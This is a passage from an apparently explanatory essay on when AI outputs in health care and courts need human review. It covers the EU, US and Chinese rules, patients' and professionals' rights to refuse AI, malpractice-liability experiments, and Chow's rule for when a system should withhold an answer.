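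In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The case involved SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed only general information and argued that the lender made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in the law, because the lender would be responsible for the decision but unable to explain the score, and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

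The same reasoning could apply to medical predictions. Suppose a European insurer stops paying for rehabilitation whenever another company's software predicts that a patient should have recovered. The prediction could count as the decision, even if an employee signs each denial letter.

The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. In SCHUFA's case, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A high rate of agreement suggests reliance but doesn't prove it, because a person can independently reach the same conclusion as a model, as the family doctors in Cusacovich and colleagues' experiment often did. An organisation could measure reliance directly by hiding the score from its staff in a random sample of cases and comparing those decisions with the rest.

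The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. Article 14 requires them to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

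Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each output first. A hospital could probably comply by letting a system act while a trained doctor watches and can reverse its actions. Utah's draft doesn't count that arrangement as meaningful review. The exception in Article 14 is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

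The duty concerning automation bias may do little on its own. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, physicians trained to question AI output still did worse when some of the advice was wrong.

EU legislators have agreed to postpone the application of Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

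### What must an insurer's doctor read?

Insurers increasingly use AI to review claims and requests for treatment, as KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer's AI tool may not base its output solely on data about a group.

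SB 1120 is unusually specific about what the reviewer must look at. A doctor who refuses treatment after reading only an AI summary has not complied, even if the summary is accurate. But the law sets no minimum time per case, so an insurer could give its doctors the records and too little time to read them.

Like Kentucky's bail system, SB 1120 treats the two possible outcomes differently. An insurer may let software approve a treatment on its own, but a person must make any refusal. This saves doctors' time for cases in which a mistake could deprive a patient of care. But no person reviews the unnecessary treatments that software approves, which cost money and can harm patients.

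The law covers plans that California regulates. It doesn't protect people with Medicare Advantage, such as the UnitedHealth patients whose families sued over nH Predict, because federal law governs their plans. In 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, but may not end payment based on the prediction alone.

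If the clinician with 300 approvals a day read only the AI's summary of each case before approving it, these tests would give very different results on whether her review counts.

| Rule | Is her review sufficient? |
|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Probably. The software must make the basis for its recommendations available, but she need not read it. |
| Utah's draft law | No, if a summary and 96 seconds are too little to judge each output. |
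| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, because she does not consider all the relevant data. |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Possibly, if she has suitable training and can reject or reverse any output. |
| California's SB 1120 | No, if the outputs are refusals of care. |

### What may a judge delegate?

Court policies are much shorter than these laws. On 31 July 2025, the US federal judiciary sent interim guidance to all its judges and staff, eight days after Judge Wingate replaced his faulty order and Judge Neals withdrew his decision. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described the guidance as general suggestions while a task force works on permanent policy.

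The federal guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases. It recommends that users review and independently verify everything an AI produces and take extreme care with novel legal questions. It also says judges are accountable for any work done with AI. It encourages but does not require courts to define which tasks their approved tools may perform.

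The advice on delegation and the advice on verification address different failures. Wingate's chambers apparently did not mean to let Perplexity decide anything, but they released an unverified draft. Another judge might ask a model which side should win, adopt its answer, and then check every case cited in the draft. That judge would have delegated the decision even though every citation was correct. A litigant could discover the lack of verification by searching for the citations, but the delegation would leave no trace unless the court kept the judge's exchange with the model.

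It is also hard to say where a core judicial function begins. A judge may ask a model only to summarise 2,000 pages of evidence, but if the summary leaves out the one email that supports the defendant, the judge may decide the case without it. Checking every statement in the summary against the record would not reveal the omission.

New York's state courts adopted an interim policy in October 2025 that lets judges and court staff use only generative AI tools the court system has approved, and only after training. It requires judges to make the decisions themselves and users to check what the tools produce. The list of approved tools mainly protects confidential information, since a secure tool can still produce a fake case. But with such a list, a clerk or an intern would at least have known which tools were off limits.

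The guidance for judges in England and Wales, last updated in October 2025, gives more detail on how to check AI output. Judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name. They must check any information from an AI before relying on it, and must read the underlying documents themselves, which is the best protection against an incomplete summary. The guidance advises against using AI to find new information that a judge cannot verify independently, and describes AI as more useful for reminding judges of material they would recognise as correct.

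That last piece of advice limits AI to tasks where human review has a good chance of working, because a judge who already knows the law can spot an error quickly. But even an experienced lawyer can mistake an invented case for a real one if it has a plausible name and states a familiar principle, and the English prosecutor who relied on *R v J* was an experienced lawyer.

People outside a judge's chambers normally can't tell whether the judge has followed this guidance. The English guidance doesn't generally require judges to disclose that they used AI, and the American guidance only recommends that they consider disclosing it. Wingate's own rule about attaching printouts of cited cases is easier to enforce, because anyone who opens the file can see that a printout is missing. But someone still has to read the printouts to catch a real case that the draft misinterprets.

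### Licensing the system instead

Some American proposals would license the AI system instead of requiring human review of each case. The most developed is the Cicero Institute's model bill for state legislatures, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). The institute is a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model laws among state legislators, has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* for its members to debate.

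The institute argues that doctors are in short supply and patients already suffer while they wait for care. It expects patients to use AI whether or not legislators approve, and considers AI inside the health system safer than unregulated apps. Its bill would let a company obtain a licence to provide clinical services through AI. At the "supervised autonomous" level, the system carries out a diagnosis or treatment while a human provider "retains intervening ability". Utah's draft would not count that as meaningful review if the treatment goes ahead when the provider does nothing. At the "fully autonomous" level, no one has to supervise individual cases, and with the right licence the system could treat critical and time-sensitive conditions.

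The bill would replace human review with measurement of the system's performance. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), which analyses the bill's September version, a company would first receive a provisional licence for two years. The company would graduate from that licence once its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".

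There is a serious argument for setting a performance standard instead of requiring human approval. When a system is already very accurate, requiring a doctor's approval can make decisions about patients less accurate as well as slower. A performance standard also applies to everything the system does and doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention, which varies over the day.

The bill would allow treatment before anyone has established how good the system is. The state would have 90 days to decide on an application. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive its provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. The evidence would come during the two-year period, from patients already relying on the system.

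A fair comparison between the system and a prudent doctor would also have both handle the same kinds of patients. A system that treats simple cases and refers the rest will have better results than the doctors who receive its referrals, even if it is worse than they are at the simple cases. Regulators would then have to choose a pass mark. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI asked at a *Newsweek* summit whether 95% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, or 80%, or 70%. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said, according to Tanner.

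The state could find it hard to restrict licensed systems if one turned out to be unsafe for some patients. Any rule that limits what AI providers may do would need the support of two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor. In the August version of the bill, four of the nine members are health professionals, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as AI, ethics or health technology. A restriction would need six votes, so the four experts could block one that all the other members supported. The Cicero Institute defends the two-thirds requirement as a way to stop doctors from protecting their incomes. Nonalgorithmic replies that the requirement, together with a cap on damages and a duty on insurers to pay, plainly serves the incomes of AI companies.

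The American Medical Association also accepts that AI may take on clinical functions, but it would license them more narrowly. Its October 2026 framework defines licensure as authorisation for a system to work in a specified clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine". This makes it clearer what a company has to prove. Evidence that software safely renews prescriptions for blood pressure tablets would support a licence for that task, but the company would need new evidence before the software could diagnose chest pain.

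Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act on 29 October 2026 and took comments until 1 December. According to Nonalgorithmic, the bill would have Medicare test payments for AI that carries out clinical tasks independently. Utah's draft would allow such AI only under temporary agreements. The two could coexist, with Medicare paying for systems that a state supervises closely. Medicare could also use the test to settle some of the dispute over review by randomly assigning some patients to the AI alone and others to the AI with a clinician who approves each output.

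An earlier bill in the House of Representatives, introduced in January 2025 by Arizona Republican David Schweikert, would let an AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The Cicero bill treats clinical AI as a professional service that states license rather than a federally regulated device, although a state can't exempt a product from federal law by renaming it. Under Schweikert's bill, a doctor might no longer review each prescription, but the FDA would have examined the software before it prescribed anything.

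## Who may refuse AI involvement, and on what conditions?

Most rules on human review require an institution to involve a person, but they rarely let anyone refuse AI involvement. A nurse might want to work without a hospital's sepsis alerts, a patient might want a doctor to read her scan unaided, and a defendant might want a judge who has not asked a language model about his case. A professional's right to refuse needs a different justification from a patient's, because a patient who turns down an accurate system mainly risks her own health, while a nurse or judge who does so risks someone else's health or freedom.

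### May a judge or a nurse decline the tool?

Judges in China have unusually broad written permission to refuse AI. Under Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), AI may not decide a case in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes, and its results serve only as a reference. All users may decline to use the courts' AI tools or stop using them. The court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026).

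The same opinions set a 2030 target for AI support at every stage of a case and encourage software that warns when rulings deviate from the usual standards. A judge may decline a program that drafts her rulings, but probably not one that compares them with other judges' rulings. If she expects an unusual ruling to count against her, accepting the draft is safer. The opinions contain no procedure for declining, no protection for a judge who does, and no requirement to count refusals, so it is unclear how much the right to decline matters in practice.

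A California bill, AB 2575, would have required hospitals and clinics to tell staff that anyone giving direct care may override clinical decision support software when they judge that the patient needs something else. According to the California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in April, the bill would have barred employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding an output or for relying on one. Workers could have complained about retaliation to the state's Labor Commissioner.

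Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse, believed she could face discipline for overriding a sepsis alert. Under the bill, her employer would have given her a written answer. Some doubt would have remained, because the bill covered only overrides within a worker's scope of practice, and a hospital could argue that cancelling a blood test is a physician's decision. Because of the word "solely", an employer could also have defended a dismissal by pointing to some other fault.

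The nurses' union that sponsored the bill argued that nurses catch errors every day that would otherwise reach patients (National Nurses United, *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*). Hospitals and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposed the bill. They argued that it was far too broad and would burden even basic medication alerts that had worked well for years. Most of the estimated cost came from disclosure, not from letting nurses disagree. The University of California expected to spend about $30 million a year on compliance, mostly to audit its systems and get information from software companies, while the Labor Commissioner expected to need more than $300,000 a year to enforce the ban on retaliation.

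Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports his objection that the Labor Commissioner would have to settle questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. The commissioner could in principle decide whether an override was the reason for a punishment without judging whether it was good medicine. But an employer would say it had punished poor care, and the commissioner would then have to judge the care. Legislators could meet the objection by having the nursing board judge the care instead.

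Newsom signed AB 1979, which from 1 January 2027 requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed clinicians keep their independent professional judgement when software informs care, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. AI also may not independently perform work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had campaigned for, Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. But nurses did not get the protection in AB 2575 from retaliation for using their independent judgement to reject an alert.

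AB 2575 would have protected a nurse who rejects a particular output, and Utah's draft law would also protect one who refuses to use the software at all. Under the draft, a hospital could not require anyone to use an AI tool "as a condition of licensure, participation, payment, coverage, or employment," Nonalgorithmic reports.

That protection may be too broad. Hospitals make surgeons count sponges whether or not they believe in counting, because a mistake harms the patient. If a tool finds cancers that radiologists miss, a radiologist who refuses to use it makes that choice for patients who never agreed to it. The case for letting a professional override a single output is much stronger, because she may have information the software lacks, as Adam Hart did when he saw his patient's dialysis catheter. Utah's clause makes more sense for untested tools. When hospitals bought Epic's first sepsis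 model, letting staff ignore it would have provided some protection against a bad purchase. A law could let hospitals require a tool once they had shown that it improved care for their own patients.

### How does liability affect the choice?

A clinician whose employer can't punish her still has to think about lawsuits. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 652 adults to judge a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and 682 others to judge one sued for missing a cancer. Each participant read one of five randomly assigned versions of the case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided with the patient or the patient's family.

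| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Judging her more harshly for dismissing a correct warning is reasonable, since the warning gave her a reason to look again. But participants saw only a case where the AI was right. If half of a tool's alarms are false, a careful radiologist has to reject many of them, and her correct rejections don't lead to lawsuits. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic". Telling participants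 how often the alarms were false removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case but made little difference in the cancer case.

On these figures, a radiologist who distrusts a tool seems legally safer leaving it off (56.3%) than using it and disagreeing (72.9%), although leaving it off means losing its correct warnings. If she has to use it, she is safer accepting its alarms. But accepting a false alarm can also do harm. For example, a stroke patient might go without a clot-dissolving drug because software wrongly flagged a bleed. The experiment did not test how jurors would judge such a case.

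Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may protect the radiologist in a malpractice case. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people considered a similar missed bleed that the AI had again flagged. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 52.9% when she had also read it beforehand without AI. A hospital might introduce two readings by the same radiologist for that reason alone. This would take longer, and the experiment with veterinary radiologists suggests it would make doctors less willing to accept the AI's advice, whether right or wrong.

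Jurors also seem to give doctors some credit for agreeing with an AI. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated an experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021). In their scenario, a doctor chose a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, and she then got worse. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. In the American sample, 1,202 adults used a seven-point scale to rate how reasonable the decision was.

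Lay jurors rated the reasonableness of the standard dose at 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's agreement therefore raised the rating of either dose by 0.42 points, while following standard care raised it by 0.29. These effects are small, and the difference between them could be due to chance. German physicians, the group from which German courts appoint medical experts, also rated the nonstandard dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, so lay jurors are not alone in giving weight to the AI's opinion.

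Utah's draft would further favor clinicians who agree with the AI. A clinician who acts on a wrong AI output would be presumed to have met the standard of care, unless the system showed something that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could rebut this by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the mistake. Neither using AI nor declining to use it would count as negligence in itself. But Nonalgorithmic describes no matching presumption for a clinician who overrides an output that turns out to be right. The draft could offer one to clinicians who record their reasons at the time, so that they would be free to do what they thought better for the patient.

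The presumption is fairer than it may look, because the hospital and the developer would remain liable for how they selected, set up and monitored the system. If the system acts before a clinician reviews the case, the draft treats whoever controls it as a health care provider, and an injured patient can recover the full amount from any one of them. To address the same problem, AB 2575 would instead have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a nurse should have overridden the output. Newsom did not discuss that clause in his veto message, so his view of it is unknown.

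### Can a patient refuse?

Patients can generally refuse a treatment for any reason, including distrust of the AI that recommended it. It is less clear whether they can refuse the AI and still receive care. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that Britain's National Health Service leaves the choice of tests and the processing of samples largely to professionals. A woman with a suspicious mole can refuse surgery, but she may have no right to insist that a person examine her biopsy without AI. She could avoid the AI by refusing the biopsy, but then she would not know whether she has cancer.

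The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning. They reasoned that doctors help patients work out what they value and act on it, that AI systems can be biased and opaque, and that patients may have rational concerns about how medical AI will affect society.

The first reason applies much more to choosing a treatment than to looking for a fracture on an X-ray. The second is weaker for a system that has done well in independent tests, and doctors can also be biased and unable to explain their decisions. Only the third would let a patient refuse a system that she agrees is better than her doctor. She might, for example, fear that hospitals will stop training doctors who can work alone. Her refusal alone will hardly prevent that, but people often decline to take part in things they can't stop.

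Iñigo de Miguel Beriain replied that the right to refuse AI involvement is sound, but he based it on autonomy and social pluralism rather than on the rationality of the patient's concerns. If the right depended on rationality, someone would have to decide whether her ideology or religion was rational. His basis fits the rest of medicine, where an adult who refuses a blood transfusion does not have to prove that her faith is true. He would limit the right if honouring it would cost too much, deprive other patients of adequate care, or make a doctor cause unnecessary harm or give futile treatment.

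*Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes focus groups in which participants wanted to be able to opt out of AI if they felt strongly, but also to dispute its recommendations and correct its mistakes. A patient who can correct a wrong entry in her record may no longer want to refuse AI.

*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* finds that neither the European Union nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognizes the right Ploug and Holm propose, which would let patients refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning. Article 22 of the GDPR does not help a patient whose doctor consults an AI but genuinely makes the decision. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* describes a proposed EU Charter for Digital Patients' Rights that would include a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions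 and a right to meaningful human contact.

### Would the patient know?

Existing laws do more to inform patients than to let them refuse. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot. This requirement doesn't cover an AI-generated score that only the nurse sees. Italy requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* explains. If hospitals apply the Italian rule literally, patients may get so many notices about minor software that they miss the one about AI used in their diagnosis.

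Tanner notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal framework for medical AI, so the rules depend largely on the state. American doctors must tell patients what is material to a treatment decision. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that some states define this by what a reasonable physician would disclose, and others by what a reasonable patient would want to know. The physician standard can reinforce silence, because if few doctors mention AI, a doctor who doesn't mention it may still meet the standard.

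A Maine law of April 2026 requires mental health therapists to get a patient's consent before using AI to record a session. It also bars them from using AI to make treatment decisions or communicate therapeutically with patients, according to Holland & Knight (2026). This ban applies whatever the patient prefers, which protects people who would never have known to object. But a patient who would rather have AI help with her treatment than wait for it can't get that help from a licensed professional.

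Many Americans could not refuse AI in their health care today because they don't know whether it is used. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares two surveys from 2026. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 16% of adults said their health care providers had ever used AI in their care, 37% thought they never had, and 46% didn't know. In the American Medical Association's survey, 81% of physicians said they used AI in their practices. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the 81% includes 9% who were not sure which uses their practice had adopted, and a doctor may use AI in her practice without using it for a particular patient.

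### Can a litigant insist on a judge who uses no AI?

A patient who distrusts an AI can at least refuse the treatment, but a defendant can't refuse the judgment. Article 5 of the Chinese opinions gives "users" the right to decline AI. This lets someone who asks a court's chatbot for help stop using it, but it doesn't obviously cover a party whose judge consults a drafting program. The opinions do not give parties a right to object to such a program. Parties' protection is the rule that a judge must make the decision.

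American federal judges and judges in England generally do not have to disclose their use of AI, so a party may never know to object. Even a party who knows about the tool may be unable to refuse it. Eric Loomis knew about his COMPAS scores, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court did not give defendants a right to refuse their use.

There are good reasons not to give litigants the same right as patients. A lawsuit has two sides. If a tenant wants a judge who works without AI and the landlord wants the earliest possible hearing, the court can't satisfy both. A defendant who faces prison has a stronger claim, because the other side is the state, and it is more reasonable to ask the state to wait.

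A litigant would also have to object before the ruling. Suppose judges who use AI and judges who don't each decide for tenants half the time, and a second judge's decision doesn't depend on the first's. If tenants could demand a judge without AI whenever they lost, they would win 75% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), although neither group of judges favours tenants. A patient, by contrast, can ask for a second opinion after seeing the AI's answer because nobody else loses when she gets one.

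It is also unclear what a judge would have to give up to work without AI. Legal databases increasingly include language models, so a complete ban could rule out ordinary research. A litigant has a better case for insisting that the judge read the evidence and not ask a model who should win. The judge could confirm both in one sentence of the ruling, although the parties would have to take the judge's word for it. Parties have more control in arbitration because it rests on their agreement. Two companies can exclude AI in their contract, but a consumer who signs a company's standard terms usually can't.

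### What makes a refusal real?

A person can really refuse AI involvement only if she knows about it in time, can get the care or decision another way without penalty, and can change her mind after the process has started.

Notice of AI use has to be specific and come before the output takes effect. "We may use AI" on an admission form does not tell a patient whether software will type up her appointment or choose her treatment. When a patient says she wants no language model involved, *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* suggests that the clinician ask what worries her, explain which parts of her care the model contributes to and whether identifiable information leaves the hospital, and then work out which uses she can avoid. Her objection may be narrower than she first stated. If she mainly fears that a technology company will see her records, a model that runs on the hospital's own computers,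 as the CORA dermatology system can, might satisfy her.

The alternative to AI must be clinically reasonable, as *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* argues, and available in time. If a Doctronic patient's tablets run out on Friday and no physician can answer until the following week, she must miss doses to refuse the software.

The ban on penalties is harder to define, because care without AI may be worse through no one's fault. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* holds that refusal should not disadvantage a patient or reduce her care, but also that a hospital need not maintain a complete parallel service without AI, and that she may have to accept a slower review. A slower review is a disadvantage, so these principles conflict unless hospitals distinguish the disadvantages of working without AI from any they add because she refused. Suppose a scan takes one day to report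 with AI and four days without it. It is fair for a patient who refuses to wait four days. If the hospital puts her behind every patient who accepted AI and she waits three weeks, it is penalising her. Charging her for the radiologist's extra time would be harder to judge, because the charge might reflect a real cost, but only patients who could afford it would have a choice.

Withdrawing midway is simple if the AI hasn't produced any output yet. After that, the hospital can switch the AI off, but the doctor can't forget what it suggested, and the mammography experiments show how strongly a suggestion can affect the person reading the scan. A patient who withdraws later therefore needs a doctor who hasn't seen the output. A litigant would need a new judge and perhaps a new hearing, which is another reason to make litigants choose early.

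### Scanners, emergencies and other patients

A modern scanner may use AI to turn raw signals into an image. A patient who refuses that AI can't have that scan, although an older machine or a different test might do. The software that marks suspected tumours is usually separate, and a hospital can leave it off. The hospital should not run it and hide the marks from the doctor. If the doctor missed a tumour that the software had found, the hospital would have had an unread warning on file, which would be bad for the patient and difficult to defend in court.

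In an emergency, an unconscious patient can't be told about the AI or choose whether it is used. Doctors normally give the treatment that a reasonable patient would accept, and most people would probably accept a tested alarm that might save their lives. Someone who objects could record a refusal in advance, as people already do for resuscitation. A conscious patient can still refuse the treatment, but if the only doctor who could assess her without the AI is an hour away, she has no practical alternative. Her protection then depends on the bedside staff, so their freedom to override the AI matters most when patients have little or no ability to refuse it themselves.

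A patient can reasonably refuse AI involvement even when the human service is less accurate, provided she knows the difference. At the detection rates in the Swedish MASAI trial, a woman who chooses standard double reading takes on a roughly 1 in 700 chance of having a cancer missed that AI-supported screening would have found. She may think that risk worth taking to have two people read her mammogram, and a doctor who gives her the figure and respects her choice has not harmed her. If unaided reading missed most cancers, a hospital could reasonably stop offering it, as it does with other outdated tests, and she would keep only the right to refuse screening.

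Refusal is harder to defend when other people bear the risk. Suppose a homeless shelter has no radiologist and uses software to read the chest X-rays that screen residents for tuberculosis. A resident who refuses the software may have the disease and infect the people who sleep near him. The shelter could offer a laboratory test of his sputum instead and ask him to sleep in a separate room until the result arrives. He could then avoid the AI without exposing anyone, but he could not refuse every test and keep his bed in the dormitory.

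Refusals can also lengthen the queue for everyone, including patients who accept AI. Suppose radiologists at a hospital have 100 hours a week to read 900 scans, and each scan takes six minutes with AI and ten without. If everyone accepts AI, the work takes 90 hours. The hospital can absorb 150 refusals a week, or one patient in six. If one in five refuses, the work takes 102 hours, and about 20 AI-assisted scans go unread every week.

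De Miguel Beriain's limit on depriving other patients seems to apply, but the shortfall is only two hours of a radiologist's time. A large hospital that could easily pay for those hours has weak grounds for rejecting refusals. A rural clinic with no radiologist may have to send the patient elsewhere. Before she decides, the clinic should tell her how far she would have to travel and how long she would have to wait.

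## How can a system calculate when to withhold an answer?

A system can withhold its answer and pass the case to a person without anyone asking, even when the patient doesn't know AI is involved and so can't refuse it. The standard way to decide when to do this is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. Under this rule, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad an error would be compared with a referral.

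Suppose a wrong answer costs C, a referral costs r, and the person who receives the referral is wrong with probability h. If the system is right with probability p, then:

Expected cost of answering = (1 − p)C

Expected cost of referring = r + hC

Answering is cheaper when:

p > 1 − r/C − h

Suppose we assign a loss of 2,000 to an error and 50 to a referral, for doctors' time and patients' waiting, and the doctor is wrong 5% of the time. The system should then refer the case when its confidence is below 1 − 50/2,000 − 0.05 = 0.925. If the doctor never made mistakes, the threshold would rise to 0.975, because referrals would prevent more errors.

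More serious errors also raise the threshold, but never above 0.95, the doctor's own accuracy. If an error cost 20,000, the threshold would be 0.9475. A hospital that insists on 99.9% confidence because lives are at stake would send many cases to doctors who are more likely than the system to get them wrong.

Slow or expensive referrals lower the threshold. If the nearest doctor is hours away and a referral costs 400, the system should answer at any confidence above 0.75. For yes-or-no questions, the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that withholding an answer makes sense only if it costs less than half as much as an error, because a random guess would be wrong only half the time.

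### What does the threshold save?

Suppose the system receives 1,000 cases. Its confidence is 0.99 in 600 of them, 0.95 in 250 and 0.80 in 150. The table shows the expected results of four policies.

| Policy | Cases answered | System's errors | Doctor's errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 48.5 | 0 | 97,000 |
| Threshold of 0.925 | 850 | 18.5 | 7.5 | 59,500 |
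| Threshold of 0.975 | 600 | 6 | 20 | 72,000 |
| Refer everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 150,000 |

Each threshold leads to 26 errors. The higher one sends the doctor another 250 cases in which she is exactly as accurate as the system, so the hospital spends 12,500 on referrals that don't benefit patients.

Raising the threshold from 0.925 to 0.975 cuts the system's coverage (the share of cases it answers) from 85% to 60% and its selective risk (the error rate among those answers) from 2.2% to 1%. A company could truthfully advertise that it had more than halved its system's error rate, even if just as many patients received a wrong answer once someone else had handled the withheld cases. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that when a system passes cases to someone else, their combined output is what matters.

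The calculation assumes that the system's confidence is calibrated. If the 250 cases at 0.95 were really right only 90% of the time, the threshold of 0.925 would cost 84,500 and a threshold of 0.975 would be better. The system doesn't need exact probabilities, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a case is on. With a threshold of 0.925, reporting 0.99 instead of 0.96 doesn't change the decision, but reporting 0.95 instead of 0.90 releases an answer that should be withheld.

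In practice, confidence scores are estimates, and the survey warns against applying Chow's formula to them directly. A hospital can instead try several thresholds on past cases with known answers, choose the one with the lowest total loss from wrong and withheld answers, and test it on cases not used to choose it.

Training can also improve calibration. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for a law firm to run on its own computer, on 10,000 legal questions to match another model's probabilities. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 50 percentage points to 2.5. It still answered only 64% of the test questions correctly, which is poor for a legal assistant, but a lawyer could at least use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

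The harm from each kind of error is harder to estimate than its probability. Demir knew of no data comparing the harm of a wrong citation with that of a needless check, and the ratio must differ between a first draft and a brief about to be filed. Whenever a firm sets a threshold, it implicitly chooses a ratio, even if it can't name one.

### What if the doctor struggles with the same cases?

The example also assumes the doctor is wrong 5% of the time in every kind of case. Suppose instead that she makes 45 of her 50 errors in the 150 cases where the system is least confident, with the other five split equally between the two easier groups. Her average error rate is still 5%, but the best policy changes completely.

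| System's confidence | Doctor's error rate | Cost of answering a case | Cost of referring a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.4% | 20 | 58 |
| 0.95 | 1% | 100 | 70 |
| 0.80 | 30% | 400 | 650 |

The system should now refer the middle group and answer the hardest cases itself, for a total cost of 89,500. With the threshold of 0.925, it would instead answer the middle group and refer the hardest cases, for a total of 134,500, which is more than the 97,000 for answering everything.

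In learning to defer, developers train a system to estimate the person's error rate for each case as well as its own. The threshold then varies from case to case, because h is now h(x), where x is the information about the case:

p(x) > 1 − r/C − h(x)

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) generalizes Chow's rule by letting the penalty for withholding an answer vary with the person's reliability on each input. Chow's fixed threshold is the special case where the person is equally reliable on all inputs.

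Estimating h(x) requires a record of what doctors decided in each kind of case and what turned out to be right. If doctors see only the cases that the system refers, the hospital will gradually lose track of how accurate they are on the rest. The hospital also has to measure their accuracy under the conditions in which they will work. The British mammogram readers, for example, caught fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they read the same images with the AI switched on than with it off.

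The hospital can also let the system refer cases to someone other than whoever is on duty. In the example, a specialist who costs 200 per case and is wrong 5% of the time would bring the cost of referring one of the hardest cases down to 300, less than the 400 for letting the system answer.

### What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often, on average, the set will contain the right one. It does not require calibrated confidence. For a chosen error rate α, the guarantee is:

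P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

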